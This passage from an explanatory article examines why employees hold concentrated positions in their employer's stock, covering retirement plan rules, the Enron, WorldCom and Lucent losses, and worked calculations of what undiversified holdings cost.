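# Employees' overinvestment in their employer's stock and optimism about its prospects

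## How employees come to own their employer's stock, and why diversification matters

Employer stock is stock in the company a person works for. Retirement specialists in the United States, where most of the research comes from, usually call it company stock. Millions of workers hold it in retirement accounts, buy it through discounted purchase plans or receive it as part of their pay. Many hold far more than financial theory recommends. *The Role of Company Stock in Defined Contribution Plans* (Mitchell and Utkus, 2002) estimated that 23 million Americans had a retirement plan that offered employer stock. Nearly 11 million of them had more than 20% of their account in it, and 5.3 million had more than 60%. Researchers have asked whether such workers misjudge risk, expect too much of their employer, know something other investors don't, or haven't got round to selling. The same questions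 now arise about employees of AI companies, many of whom hold shares in the firms whose prospects and dangers they are asked to judge.

### Routes to ownership

The most studied route to owning employer stock is the 401(k) plan, a workplace retirement account. Workers contribute part of each paycheck before income tax and choose investments from a menu drawn up by the employer or an administrator. *Employer Stock in Retirement Plans* (Purcell, 2003), a report for the US Congress, contrasts this with the older defined benefit pension, in which the employer promises an income for life and must cover any shortfall. In a 401(k) plan, workers get whatever the contributions and returns add up to. If the menu includes employer stock, workers decide how much of their own contributions to put in it. Mitchell and Utkus found that only 3% of plans offered employer stock, but these were mostly the plans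 of large companies.

Many employers add a match, a contribution that depends on how much the worker puts in. Some employers choose to pay the match in cash for the worker to invest, and others pay it in employer stock or direct the money into that stock.

The Pension Protection Act of 2006 set rules for when workers may sell employer stock held in some retirement plans. Under the IRS's *Diversification Requirements for Certain Defined Contribution Plans* (2010), workers may move their own contributions out of publicly traded employer stock without a waiting period, and the employer's contributions after three years of service. Plans must allow these moves at least once a quarter and offer at least three diversified alternatives.

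Workers had much less freedom before that. In *The Role of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans*, his testimony to a House subcommittee after Enron collapsed, VanDerhei (2002) reported a quick, non-random survey of benefits specialists. Among plans where the employer's contribution had to go into employer stock, 27% restricted its sale for as long as the worker stayed in the plan, and 60% until the worker reached a set age or length of service. Workers therefore did not choose all of the concentration in account records from those years.

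The IRS defines an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) as a retirement plan designed to invest primarily in employer stock. The employer sets it up and, according to the Congressional Research Service, is the only contributor. In a leveraged ESOP, the plan borrows money to buy a large block of shares, the company's yearly contributions pay off the loan, and shares pass into workers' accounts as the debt shrinks. A worker who is at least 55 and has ten years in the plan may diversify up to a quarter of the shares, and about five years later up to half. In an example from the National Center for Employee Ownership's *Who is required to be eligible to diversify holdings in an ESOP*, a woman who turns 55 after eight years in the plan has to wait until she is 57. The 2006 right to sell does not cover ESOPs that are separate from any 401(k) money.

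NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) counts 6,609 employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs) in 2023, with about 11 million active participants. Employer securities made up about two-thirds of plan assets in privately held companies but under a tenth in listed companies. The share in listed companies is probably lower because many large companies run a combined plan (a KSOP), which holds workers' own 401(k) savings alongside the ESOP shares.

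Employee stock purchase plans (ESPPs) let workers choose to buy company shares through payroll deductions, usually at a discount. For a plan to qualify for favourable tax treatment, the Internal Revenue Code requires the company to offer it to nearly all employees, limits each person to $25,000 of stock a year, and sets a minimum price of 85% of the stock's market value at the start of the offer or on the day of purchase, whichever is lower. If the stock trades at $100 at the start and $120 on the purchase date, the employee can pay as little as $85. Some plans restrict when employees can sell. Where they can sell immediately, they can collect the discount with almost no risk, so joining an ESPP is weak evidence of faith in the company. Keeping the shares is better evidence, but employees also have a tax reason to do so, because the favourable treatment requires them to hold the shares for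 two years from the offer and one year from the purchase.

Employers grant stock options and restricted stock as pay. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $10, the option is worth exercising when the share trades at $25 but not at $8. Restricted stock units, which FINRA's *Questions Employees Should Ask About Stock Awards* describes alongside options, are promises of shares that cost the employee nothing. (FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, uses the abbreviation ESOP for stock option plans, which are different from the retirement plans above.) The employer decides who gets an award, and the employee earns it by staying, a process called vesting. After vesting, an employee of a listed company can generally exercise the options or sell the shares, subject to company trading rules. An employee of a private company has no public market to sell in and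 usually waits for a tender offer, which is an organized sale at a set price, or for a stock market listing. Even after a listing, a lock-up agreement typically bars employees from selling for some months.

### What diversification does

A share price moves partly because of events that affect most companies, such as a recession or a change in interest rates, and partly because of events that affect one company, such as a failed product, a lawsuit or a fraud. The risk of the second kind of event is called company-specific risk. Someone who owns a single stock bears all of it, but owning shares in hundreds of companies removes most of it, because one firm's bad year tends to coincide with another's good one.

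VanDerhei compared the risk of a single stock with that of a fund tracking the S&P 500 index of large US companies, assuming that both return 11% a year on average. In the middle half of outcomes, the fund's annual return ranged from -2.2% to 24.2%, while the single stock's ranged from -32.8% to 54.8%. Stocks of large, famous companies are somewhat less volatile than that, but Mitchell and Utkus found that even the biggest stocks in the index were at least twice as volatile as the index itself.

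Investors generally earn no extra return for bearing company-specific risk. If a stock did offer a higher expected return for that risk, investors with broad portfolios, who are barely affected by it, would buy the stock until its price rose and the extra return disappeared. Investors are therefore compensated only for the risk of the market as a whole, which diversification cannot remove. Purcell concludes that whatever return a worker expects from employer stock, some diversified portfolio offers the same expected return with less risk.

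VanDerhei pointed out that many workers, especially young ones, are cautious investors who would put a good part of their account into bonds or guaranteed products if left alone. A match in employer stock moves them into shares, which have a higher expected return than bonds. In plans where the employer directed its contributions into its own stock, participants held 82% of their balances in shares of some kind, against 74% in plans where participants chose how to invest those contributions. An employer could provide the same benefit by putting the match into a broad stock fund, without tying the account to one company.

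Employees who own their employer's stock face a further problem that outside shareholders don't, because their wages, promotions and jobs already depend on the company. When the company does badly, its shares fall and it lays people off, often in the same months, so workers can lose the savings they meant to live on between jobs, as many did at Enron. Mitchell and Utkus write that owning employer stock makes income from work and income from capital rise and fall together. They cite research by other economists that found changes in pay within occupations were largely unrelated to the stock market as a whole but, in several occupations, were related to the returns of large companies or particular industries. On that evidence, young workers have good reason to own stocks in general but avoid their employer's.

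Congress had the same worry about older pensions, known as defined benefit plans. Since 1974 it has limited these plans to holding 10% of their assets in employer stock, and a federal agency insures their benefits up to a ceiling. Congress did not apply either protection to 401(k) plans.

### Why companies offer it all the same

Most executives who put employer stock in a retirement plan believe that owners work harder. Mitchell and Utkus (2002) found the evidence for this inconclusive. In one study they cite, companies with ESOPs had about 6% higher productivity, but the gains looked smallest in large firms, where one worker's effort hardly moves the share price and each can leave the effort to others. Newer evidence is more favorable. *Employee Share Ownership, Management Practices, and Labor Productivity* (Kurtulus, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,200 US manufacturing sites whose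 companies had ESOPs with 37,800 whose companies had none, and estimated that adopting an ESOP raised output per hour by 5.6 to 6.7%. The figure was about 13% when companies also had group bonuses for ordinary workers. Companies choose whether to adopt an ESOP, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the study corrected for that choice. Even if ESOPs do raise productivity, that does not make a company's stock a suitable place for its workers' savings.

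Retention is a plainer motive, and it explains vesting: an employee who leaves early gives up the unvested part of an award.

Tax breaks also encourage employee stock ownership. A 2001 law let companies deduct the dividends on ESOP shares even when workers reinvested them, and Mitchell and Utkus describe how an employer could get this deduction by amending an ordinary 401(k) plan to make part of it an ESOP. Selling to an ESOP gives owners of private firms tax advantages and a buyer for their shares.

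Mitchell and Utkus doubt some employers' belief that contributing stock is cheaper than contributing cash. In their example, a company earns $1 billion a year and has 200 million shares priced at $80, and a $50 million contribution costs existing shareholders $50 million whether the company pays it in cash or in new shares. The cash contribution cuts reported earnings per share from $5.00 to $4.75, which shareholders notice. Issuing new shares lowers the value of each existing share by about 0.3%, which is hard to distinguish from the ordinary daily movement of the price.

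Companies also use employee stock ownership as a defence against takeover, because employees tend to side with management when an unwelcome bidder appears. In the 65 large plans that Mitchell and Utkus examined, participants held on average 5.9% of the company's shares, enough to matter in a close vote. Polaroid used an ESOP in 1988 to fight off a bid from Shamrock Holdings. It stayed independent but went bankrupt in 2001, and its employees lost much of what they had in the plan.

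Several of these purposes work only if employees keep the stock, which leaves them undiversified. Large employers could reply that their workers had more than a 401(k) plan for retirement. Of the 96 largest corporate plans in Mitchell and Utkus's sample, 95 belonged to companies that also ran a defined benefit pension. But those pensions build up most of their value late in a career, so a worker who loses the job at 40 has little pension to fall back on.

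### Four claims that need separate evidence

At least four claims about employees and their employer's stock can each be true without the others: that employees hold too much of it, that they underrate its risk, that they overrate its returns, and that they have private information, meaning knowledge about the company's value that the share price doesn't yet reflect. Writers on the subject often go from saying that employees hold a lot of employer stock to saying that they are too optimistic about their employer, without separating these claims.

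Dana, a hypothetical engineer at a listed pump maker, has $200,000 in her 401(k). Of this, $120,000 is in her employer's stock, because the company made its matching contributions in shares and she never moved them. She knows that a single stock swings far more than a fund, expects this one to do no better than the market, and has no information that other investors lack. She holds too much of the stock even though everything she believes about it is right.

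Now suppose the plan caps employer stock at 5%, so that she has only $10,000 in it. She might think the pump maker is safer than a fund of 500 companies but expect only an ordinary return from it. She would then be underestimating the risk, though she would probably lose little by it. Or she might understand the risk but expect 20% a year because the stock has returned that lately, which would be a mistake about returns. Or she might judge both sensibly and learn, a week before the announcement, that the largest customer has cancelled its order, which is private information and a reason to own less of the stock.

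Employees' high expectations for their employer's stock are not a mistake if they are based on good private information, but Mitchell and Utkus suspected that employees mostly just felt well informed. Employees may also hold a lot of the stock for reasons unrelated to expected returns. Purcell notes that some buy it out of loyalty or because they enjoy being an owner. How much is too much depends on what else a person has. Many advisers set the limit for any single company at 10 to 20% of a portfolio, but a worker with a paid-off house, a pension and a spouse employed elsewhere can bear the risk of a larger holding better than one with nothing outside the account.

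Different kinds of evidence support different claims. Corporate collapses show that workers can lose their savings and jobs together, but the famous cases don't show how often this happens. Calculations estimate the cost of a concentrated holding, under stated assumptions about volatility and other wealth, but don't explain why anyone has one. Account records are much better evidence of behaviour, because they show what workers bought and whether they bought more after the stock had done well or when the employer paid its match in stock. They don't cover workers' beliefs or other assets, and Purcell's figures, which come from company filings, exclude shares that workers held through ESPPs, options and ordinary ESOPs.

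Surveys measure beliefs directly, though people may not act on what they tell an interviewer. To find out whether employees have useful information about their employer's prospects, researchers have to look at how the stock performed after employees bought or sold it. If good returns regularly followed heavy buying, that would suggest employees' confidence reflected knowledge rather than optimism or habit. Changes in the rules on selling help show whether employees hold the stock by choice or because they have to. If workers sell soon after gaining the right to, the old rule was keeping them in the stock. If they don't sell, they may like the stock or may never have looked at their account, and researchers need a survey or a closer comparison to tell which.

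## What employees lost at Enron, WorldCom and Lucent

At the end of 2000, current and former employees of Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, had $2.1 billion in its 401(k) plan. They held 62% of that money in Enron stock, then trading at $83 a share, according to Choi, Laibson and Madrian in *Are Empowerment and Education Enough?* Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. By January the shares were worth less than 70 cents, according to Purcell (2002) in *The Enron Bankruptcy and Employer Stock in Retirement Plans*.

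The day after it filed for bankruptcy, Enron fired about 4,500 people in Houston. Many received $4,500 in severance before deductions, although company policy had promised an average of about $37,000. A former employee gave these figures at a Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs hearing two months after the bankruptcy, transcribed in *Retirement Insecurity* (2002).

### Who put the stock in the plan

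Enron's workers had 18 alternatives to Enron stock, according to securities filings cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Betting It All on Company Stock Is Risky Business*. They could move their own contributions among them on any trading day. But Enron paid its matching contributions in its own stock, and workers could not sell those shares until they turned 50. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, called this a perpetual lockdown for anyone who joined the company young.

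But the lockdown covered only a small part of the stock. Purcell cites Enron's estimate, published in the New York Times, that employees had bought 89% of the Enron shares in the plan and the rest came from the match. At the end-of-2000 price, that is about $1.16 billion of stock bought by employees and about $140 million contributed by the company. The low figure for the match is plausible because Enron added the stock match only in 1998, according to testimony by Mikie Rath, its benefits manager. *Company stock slams 401(k)s* (Costello, 2001) also put the usual company match at only about 3% of salary.

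But the 89% doesn't mean that workers decided to put more than half their savings into one company, because a rising share price can also increase a stock's share of an account. Costello reports that Enron stock rose 1,400% in the 1990s. A worker who put $10,000 into Enron at the start of the decade and $10,000 into a fund that tripled would have finished with $150,000 in Enron and $30,000 in the fund. Enron would then make up 83% of her account, although she had split her money evenly and never bought another share. The plan totals don't show how much of the 62% came from the rising share price and how much from new purchases.

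Some workers came to own Enron stock without choosing it. In July 1997 Enron took over Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility whose employees had been putting savings into its stock since 1978. William Miller, who ran the local electrical workers' union, testified that Enron automatically converted their shares into its own and offered no alternative. The conversion moved their money from a regulated utility into a much riskier business. They could later sell the shares they had bought with their own contributions. It is unclear whether Enron's estimate counts the converted shares as employee purchases.

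Gary Kemper, a maintenance foreman in Oregon, lost nearly $200,000 on the Enron shares he had received as matching contributions. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was too conservative to put much of his own contributions into Enron. He could not sell the matching shares until he turned 50, but he still held them in his late fifties. "I was enjoying it while [the stock] was going up," he said.

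### What executives told staff

Throughout 2001, Enron's leaders told employees that the stock would rise. Deborah Perrotta, a senior administrative assistant in Houston, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that Jeffrey Skilling, the new chief executive, promised at an all-employee meeting in February that the stock would reach $120 by the end of the year. The shares had traded at about $80 in late January. Miller's members heard the same target in April.

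Skilling resigned on August 14, and Kenneth Lay, the chairman, became chief executive again. That day Lay emailed staff that Enron's performance had "never been stronger." On August 27 he announced a grant of stock options and predicted a significantly higher share price. On September 26, with the stock at about $27, he called it an incredible bargain and said the third quarter looked great, according to Lieberman. On October 16 Enron announced a $1 billion charge against its earnings.

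Sherron Watkins, a vice president, had already warned Lay in mid-August, when she wrote to him questioning the company's accounting. Lay had also been selling millions of dollars of his own shares, and Miller said union members wondered why he would do that if business was so good. An Enron spokesman told Costello that the company had not encouraged employees to buy the stock.

Perrotta remembered no explicit pressure to buy. She described meetings full of charts and profit announcements, and a general feeling that this was a chance to make money. Outside analysts were praising the company too. She lost $40,000 even though she had put part of her account elsewhere.

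The testimony of Cindy Olson, Enron's head of human resources, is harder to interpret. Over three years she sold $6.5 million of stock, mostly from options. She said a financial adviser had told her that she was too emotionally attached to Enron and "had to almost pry it out of my hands." She had also fallen out with Skilling and was thinking of leaving. Olson was a defendant in lawsuits over the collapse, so she had good reason to say that she sold on advice rather than inside knowledge. But she kept 3,000 shares in Enron's employee stock ownership plan even after hearing Watkins's concerns in August, which supports her account. She sold them just before the bankruptcy for about $2 each.

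According to Miller, workers in Portland were loyal to the old utility and thought little of Enron. They still lost heavily, and one member he named lost $985,000. A large holding of Enron stock is therefore poor evidence that its owner believed in the company.

### The blackout

In the autumn of 2001, Enron moved its 401(k) plan from Northern Trust to a new administrator, Hewitt Associates. Administrators normally freeze accounts during such a move while the old firm closes its books and the new one checks the data. Enron's freeze came just as its finances were collapsing, and it became the most notorious part of the story.

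| Date in 2001 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| January 25 | Close to the year's high | $81.38 |
| September 27 | First complaints of blocked accounts in Portland | $25.25 |
| October 19 | New loans from accounts stop | $26.05 |
| October 26 | Last day to move money between investments | $15.40 |
| November 13 | Workers can move money again | $9.98 |
| November 20 | End of the freeze according to the original notice | $6.99 |
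| Late November | Last days before the bankruptcy | $0.36 |

Witnesses from Enron and both administrators agreed on the main dates. Workers could make their last changes on Friday, October 26, and could trade again on Tuesday, November 13, after missing 11 trading days. Over that period the stock fell 35%, from $15.40 to $9.98. In a press release quoted by the magazine CFO, Enron counted 10 trading days and a fall of 28%, from $13.81. But workers could no longer sell when the stock was at $13.81; the last price they could have sold at was Friday's $15.40.

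The freeze may have lasted longer for some workers. Their notice gave November 20 as the end date. Enron reopened the accounts a week early, but Perrotta said the email she got on November 14 announced a new website without mentioning that people could move their money. Anyone who waited until November 20 saw the price fall 55%.

Starting on September 27, workers in Portland told their union that they could see their accounts online but couldn't make changes. The utility blamed technical problems. The union had also heard that the freeze would begin on October 19, but Rath said that date applied only to loan applications. The September complaints were still in dispute at the hearing.

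On October 25, the day before the freeze, Enron asked Northern Trust whether the move could be postponed, and Northern Trust suggested the end of March. Enron decided that same day to go ahead. Olson and Rath explained that they could not have told more than 20,000 participants in time. About half were retirees outside the company's offices, and the anthrax scare had slowed the mail.

The freeze cost workers much less than the long decline before it. Enron's stock fell from $83 at the end of 2000 to $15.40 on October 26, a loss of $67.60 a share. It lost another $5.42 during the freeze, about 7% of the total decline, and most of the remaining $9.98 afterward. If the freeze ran from September 27 to November 19, as the union dated it, it accounts for about 22% of the decline. The loss during the freeze was still serious for anyone who wanted to sell on October 29. But during most of the decline,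 workers could have sold the shares they had bought themselves.

Lieberman asked Perrotta whether her colleagues would have been too loyal to sell even without a freeze. She thought they would have sold once Enron admitted its losses on October 16. They could still sell for more than a week after that announcement. No one at the hearing gave a count of those who did, and when a senator asked Olson whether other workers had moved out of the stock, she didn't know.

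### Reconciling the loss estimates

Senator Susan Collins told the hearing that an estimated 15,000 employees had lost $1.3 billion from their 401(k) accounts. That is almost exactly the value of the plan's Enron stock at the end of 2000, which made up 62% of its $2.1 billion in assets. Her figure therefore matches the loss if every share the plan held then had fallen from $83 to nothing. It does not account for any shares that workers bought or sold during 2001.

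Costello instead reports that 11,000 employees lost about $1 billion within six weeks in October and November, as the price fell from the $30s to pennies. This can't be right for the 401(k) plan unless workers had bought huge numbers of shares during the year. At $83 each, $1.3 billion of stock is about 15.7 million shares. At $39, those shares would have been worth only about $610 million, less than the reported loss. The estimate may include stock held outside the plan, or it may attribute a whole year's losses to those six weeks. Attorneys quoted in the Los Angeles Times also put the loss at more than $1 billion, but didn't limit it to six weeks. Opportunity Institute's *After Enron* gives about the same total loss for 20,000 employees. The employee counts probably differ partly because some include retirees.

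Miller's best guess was that 3,100 employees and retirees in Portland had lost more than $800 million. That would be over 60% of Collins's total, though the Portland group was only about a fifth of the people she counted. His figure is possible, since Portland had many long-serving workers with large accounts, but Miller had no plan data. He said the union had been asking the company for figures since October and had received nothing.

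Perrotta cited a poll in which 482 former employees and shareholders reported 401(k) losses of $363 million, an average of about $750,000 each. Collins's figures imply an average of about $87,000. People with the largest losses were presumably the most likely to answer a poll, speak to a reporter or testify in Washington.

Bill Quinlan had one of the largest losses that reporters documented. He pumped gas on a stretch of pipeline for 30 years and kept adding Enron shares to his 401(k) until he had more than $1 million. After Enron went bankrupt, he had around $10,000. "I just didn't keep track of the business end," he told Costello. He was 65 and had a small pension and Social Security to live on.

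Much of Quinlan's million must have been price gains rather than money he had paid in, but the loss was still real because he could have sold. Losses can also be compared with contributions. In *No More Enrons*, Weller and Eisenbrey imagined a worker on average wages who had put 10% of her pay into Enron stock every year since 1980. By 2001, she would have lost 94 cents of every dollar she put in, after inflation. If she had put half the money into bonds and half into a stock index fund, she would have gained $1.56 on every dollar.

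### WorldCom and Lucent

WorldCom, a telephone and internet company, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, weeks after admitting that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investments. Choi and colleagues group it with Enron because its workers also held a large percentage of their 401(k) assets in company stock. Both stocks lost most of their value before the companies publicly disclosed accounting problems. WorldCom's stock had traded above $60 in 1999 and was already below $1 the day before the company disclosed the fraud. Enron's had lost two-thirds of its value before October 16.

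Lucent is a more ordinary case. AT&T spun off the telephone equipment maker in the mid-1990s, and its shares rose nearly eightfold before crashing in 2000, when the telecom boom ended. Lucent never went bankrupt, and it merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006. Costello reports that company stock in Lucent's 401(k) plan lost about $900 million but doesn't say over what period, so the figure can't be compared closely with Enron's. A Lucent spokeswoman replied that the company did not require or encourage employees to invest in its stock and offered 16 mutual funds. This could be true only of workers' own contributions, because Lucent paid its matching contributions in shares. According to the Los Angeles Times, companies that did this usually barred workers from selling those shares until they neared retirement.

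Lucent had accounting problems too, but they explain much less of its fall. Late in 2000 it cut $679 million from the revenue it had just reported for one quarter. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with improperly booking about $1.1 billion of revenue in its 2000 fiscal year. That was a small part of annual sales of more than $30 billion, and the stock had begun falling in January 2000, when Lucent missed its profit forecasts. Lucent fell mostly because its customers stopped buying equipment. Workers who held only Lucent stock could have lost most of their savings even if its accounts had been honest.

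### Why these cases prove less than they seem to

People know about Enron's 401(k) plan because Enron failed. Its concentration in company stock was high but not exceptional. In Purcell's table of large plans, ExxonMobil's had the same share in company stock as Enron's, 62%, while Coca-Cola's had 81% and Procter & Gamble's 91.5%. None of those three companies collapsed. In a later report, Purcell lists nine companies besides Enron whose workers' accounts were badly hurt by falling stock prices, among them Rite Aid, Nortel and Qwest. But finding out how often concentrated holdings end badly would require following every company with a concentrated plan, including the ones that did well.

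Professional investors believed much the same false accounts as Enron's employees did, so the losses do not show that employees are more gullible about their employer than other investors are. Senators at the hearing reported that public retirement funds had lost $127 million on Enron in Georgia and $11.3 million in Hawaii. Those losses made little difference to the funds because they had spread their money across many investments, whereas Enron's workers had 62% of their plan in the company's stock.

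## Calculating the cost of holding too much employer stock

An employee deciding how much employer stock to hold can estimate what the risk costs her, even though she can't know whether her company will turn out like Enron or like ExxonMobil. The estimate depends mainly on how volatile the stock and the market each are, and how closely the two move together.

Volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns, measures the size of the swings. A stock with an average return of 8% and a volatility of 40% returns between -32% and 48% in roughly two years out of three. Variance is volatility squared. If a portfolio has a share *w* in employer stock and the rest in a fund that tracks the market, then

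portfolio variance = w²s² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w) × c × s × m

Here *s* is the volatility of the employer's stock, *m* is the volatility of the market, and *c* is the correlation between the stock and the market, which is 1 if they move in lockstep and 0 if they are unrelated.

As an illustration, suppose the stock's volatility is 40%, the market's is 16% and the correlation is 0.4. For an employee with half her money in each, the three terms are:

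- 0.5² × 0.40² = 0.0400
- 0.5² × 0.16² = 0.0064
- 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.40 × 0.16 = 0.0128

They add up to 0.0592, so the portfolio's volatility is the square root of that, or 24.3%. With 20% in employer stock, the volatility is 17.6%, not much more than the fund's 16%, but with everything in employer stock, it is 40%.

### Turning risk into money

In the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory of stock returns, beta measures a stock's market risk, the part that investors are paid to bear. Beta equals the stock's correlation with the market times the stock's volatility divided by the market's, which here is 0.4 × 40 / 16, or 1. If safe investments pay 3% and the market is expected to return 5 points more, the employer's stock has an expected return of 3% + 1 × 5%, or 8%, the same as the market fund. An employee who moves all her money from the fund to the stock takes on two and a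 half times the volatility and gets no extra expected return.

Investors in the market fund get 5 points of return above the safe rate for bearing 16% volatility. At the same rate, someone bearing 40% volatility should get 40/16 × 5, or 12.5 points, for a total return of 15.5% including the 3% safe rate. In principle she could get that by borrowing $1.50 at 3% for every dollar of her own and putting the $2.50 into the fund. She would expect to earn 20 cents and pay 4.5 cents in interest, leaving 15.5 cents, and her volatility would be 40%.

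The stock falls short of that return by 7.5 percentage points a year. Even and Macpherson (2004), in *The Causes and Consequences of Pension Fund Holdings of Employer Stock*, call this shortfall the nondiversification cost.

Over ten years, a dollar growing at 8% a year becomes $2.16. An investor who requires a 15.5% return would need $4.22. Dividing $2.16 by $4.22 gives 0.51, so a dollar of the stock is worth about 51 cents to someone who owns nothing else. The half-and-half portfolio also has an expected return of 8%, but given its volatility, the investor would require 3% + 24.3/16 × 5%, or 10.6%. At that rate she would need $2.74 after ten years, so each dollar in the portfolio is worth about 79 cents to her.

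The last column of the table attributes the whole loss to the employer stock, since the fund on its own loses nothing.

| Share in employer stock | Volatility | Return needed | Ten-year value per dollar of portfolio | Loss per dollar of employer stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 8.0% | $1.00 | none |
| 20% | 17.6% | 8.5% | $0.95 | $0.23 |
| 25% | 18.4% | 8.8% | $0.93 | $0.27 |
| 50% | 24.3% | 10.6% | $0.79 | $0.42 |
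| 60% | 27.2% | 11.5% | $0.73 | $0.46 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 15.5% | $0.51 | $0.49 |

Dana, the hypothetical pump engineer, has $120,000 of her $200,000 account in employer stock, so the 60% row applies to her. If she has no other wealth and keeps that mix for ten years, her portfolio is worth about $55,000 less to her than its market value.

### Published estimates

The best-known estimate comes from Meulbroek (2005), in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, who found that employees with a quarter of their assets in company stock sacrifice 42% of the stock's market value. She developed the method in *The Efficiency of Equity-Linked Compensation* (2001) for executives paid in stock or options. Ramaswamy (2002), in *Company Stock and Pension Plan Diversification*, describes Meulbroek's figure as the discount on the share price that would give the employee as much expected return for each unit of risk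 as the market offers.

Other researchers have reported the 42% in ways that change its meaning. Huberman and Sengmueller (2004), in *Performance and Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans*, describe it as a loss of 42% of employees' wealth at the fifth of firms with the most company stock. But an employee who loses 42% of the value of a quarter of her assets loses about 10% of the total. Even and Macpherson write that $100,000 of employer stock is worth only $42,000 to an undiversified holder, which would be a loss of 58%, apparently because they took 42% to be the share of the value that remains.

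Meulbroek's 42% is well above the 27% in the table for the same one-quarter share, so she must have assumed riskier stocks, a longer holding period or a higher risk premium. With the inputs used here, the loss would reach 42% after about 16 years. *The Law and Economics of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (Benartzi, Thaler, Utkus and Sunstein, 2007) puts the value of a dollar of company stock at less than 50 cents for workers who expect to stay with the company for many years. That is close to the 51 cents in the bottom row, but it does not apply to someone with a small holding she plans to sell next year.

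Even and Macpherson calculated the cost for actual companies, using 18,979 pension filings from 1990 to 1998 and each company's daily stock returns over the previous year. The average stock was nearly four times as volatile as the market. An employee who held only her employer's stock gave up an average of 27 percentage points of expected return a year, and the median was 20. The average was 48 points among the smallest third of companies and 13 among the largest third.

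These costs are much higher than the 7.5 points in the example, partly because the market was unusually calm in those years, with daily swings that correspond to a volatility of about 11% a year. When the market is calmer, diversified investors take less risk for their return, so a single stock compares worse. The averages also seem to imply a market premium of nearly 9 points, while the example assumes 5. A lower premium would reduce the estimates proportionally.

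Ramaswamy instead estimated the price of insurance, in the form of a contract that pays the holder of employer stock the higher of the return on the stock and the return on a diversified portfolio. Even and Macpherson report his estimate of the premium as about $178 a year for each $1,000 of stock. For the stock in the example, the same kind of option formula gives about $145. The premium is more than the stock's risk costs the holder, because the insurance also lets her keep all the gains when the stock beats the market. She could get rid of the risk for almost nothing by selling the stock and buying the fund.

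These calculations estimate what employees should expect to lose. Even and Macpherson (2007), in *Pension investments in employer stock*, looked at the returns that pension plans actually earned. They found that concentrated investments in employer stock substantially reduced risk-adjusted returns, while modest holdings had a negligible effect. The example has the same pattern, because doubling a small share in employer stock more than triples the loss.

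A plan's average can hide large individual holdings, though. Suppose a plan has 20% of its money in employer stock. If every worker holds 20%, each loses about 4.5% of their account's value over ten years. If half of them hold 40% and the rest hold none, the average loss is about 7.5%, all of it borne by the workers who hold the stock.

### What lowers or raises the cost

The $55,000 estimate for Dana assumed that the account was all she had. If she also has $400,000 in diversified investments elsewhere, her employer's stock is 20% of her wealth, and the cost falls to about $27,000. She could reduce it further by choosing other investments that don't tend to fall when her employer's stock does. An oil worker, for instance, could avoid funds that hold a lot of oil companies. Even and Macpherson point out that their estimates leave out workers' other investments and their ability to choose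 ones that offset the risk of their employer's stock, and so overstate the cost for workers who have such investments.

How long an employee has to hold the stock matters as much. To someone who owns nothing but the stock in the example, a dollar of it is worth about 93 or 94 cents if she has to hold it for one year, 82 cents for three years and 26 cents for twenty. A rule that lets workers sell after three years therefore removes much of the cost, if they do sell.

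A purchase-plan discount can make up for some of the risk, but not for long. If an employee with no other wealth buys $1 of stock for 85 cents and keeps it, the cost of the risk equals the discount after about two and a half years.

Wages usually raise the cost. Suppose Dana has no outside investments and, as an extreme assumption, $200,000 of her future pay rises and falls exactly as her employer's stock does. Because she already bears that risk through her job, adding $120,000 of the stock now costs her about $71,000, up from $55,000. If her pay tended to rise when the stock fell, the stock would partly insure her income. Even and Macpherson allow for this case, but few jobs seem to fit it.

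The calculation also relies on the capital asset pricing model, which has known problems. Even and Macpherson cite research by Fama and French, who found that stocks' returns don't follow beta as the model predicts, and that company size and other factors help explain them. The measured cost could therefore be too high or too low. If employees know more about their company than outsiders, as *Inside Information and Own Company Stock Puzzle* proposes, its stock is less risky for them than its volatility suggests.

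Few workers can borrow at the safe rate to buy shares, which weakens Meulbroek's argument that company stock is inefficient even for employees who like risk. The argument assumes they could instead diversify and borrow to reach the level of risk they want. If the employee in the example had to pay 6% on the $1.50 she borrowed, the leveraged portfolio would return only 11%, and the employer stock would be worth 76 cents on the dollar by comparison.

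That reply doesn't apply to cautious workers, who would never choose 40% volatility and may value the stock at less than 51 cents. Even and Macpherson cite an estimate by Brennan and Torous that holding a dollar of a typical stock for ten years is worth the same to an investor as a certain 36 cents. The figure depends on how risk-averse the investor is assumed to be.

Employers bear some of the cost too. When a company pays a worker $1 in stock that she values at 58 cents, it could instead sell the stock to diversified investors for $1 and give her more than 58 cents but less than $1 in cash. Meulbroek concludes that matching contributions in cash would make both sides better off. This holds unless paying in stock raises productivity or saves tax by enough to cover the difference.

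Pension plans respond to the cost, but only a little. After allowing for other differences between plans and their workers, Even and Macpherson estimated that going from one of the least costly stocks to one of the most costly lowered the chance that a plan held any employer stock by 9 percentage points and the share of assets in that stock by 5.6 points.

### Why a good outcome doesn't justify the risk

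Many employees with concentrated holdings do well. In the example, if returns follow the usual bell-curve assumptions, the employer's stock has about a 28% chance of beating the market fund over ten years. The stock and the fund have the same average outcome, but a few enormous gains pull up the stock's average. The median holder of the stock ends up with about half as much as she would have had in the fund.

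If the employees of 1,000 unrelated companies with stocks like this one put everything into employer stock, workers at around 280 of the companies would finish ahead of the market. Their success would not show that they knew more than the workers at the other 720, who took the same bet, but they might well conclude that they had been right to trust their employer.

Bad outcomes can mislead in the same way. Enron workers' concentration in company stock was a mistake even before the company collapsed because, as Meulbroek argues in *Company Stock in Pension Plans*, it was already costly. If Enron had prospered, the workers would have been richer, but their decision would have been just as costly when they made it.

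To justify her holding, Dana would need a good reason, before she knew the result, to expect a higher return. With 60% of her wealth in employer stock, she would have to expect it to return nearly 14% a year, rather than the 8% that investors generally expect, to be as well compensated for her risk as someone in the fund. With 20% of her wealth in the stock, she would have to expect 10.5%.

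## What retirement account records show about past returns, employer matches and inertia

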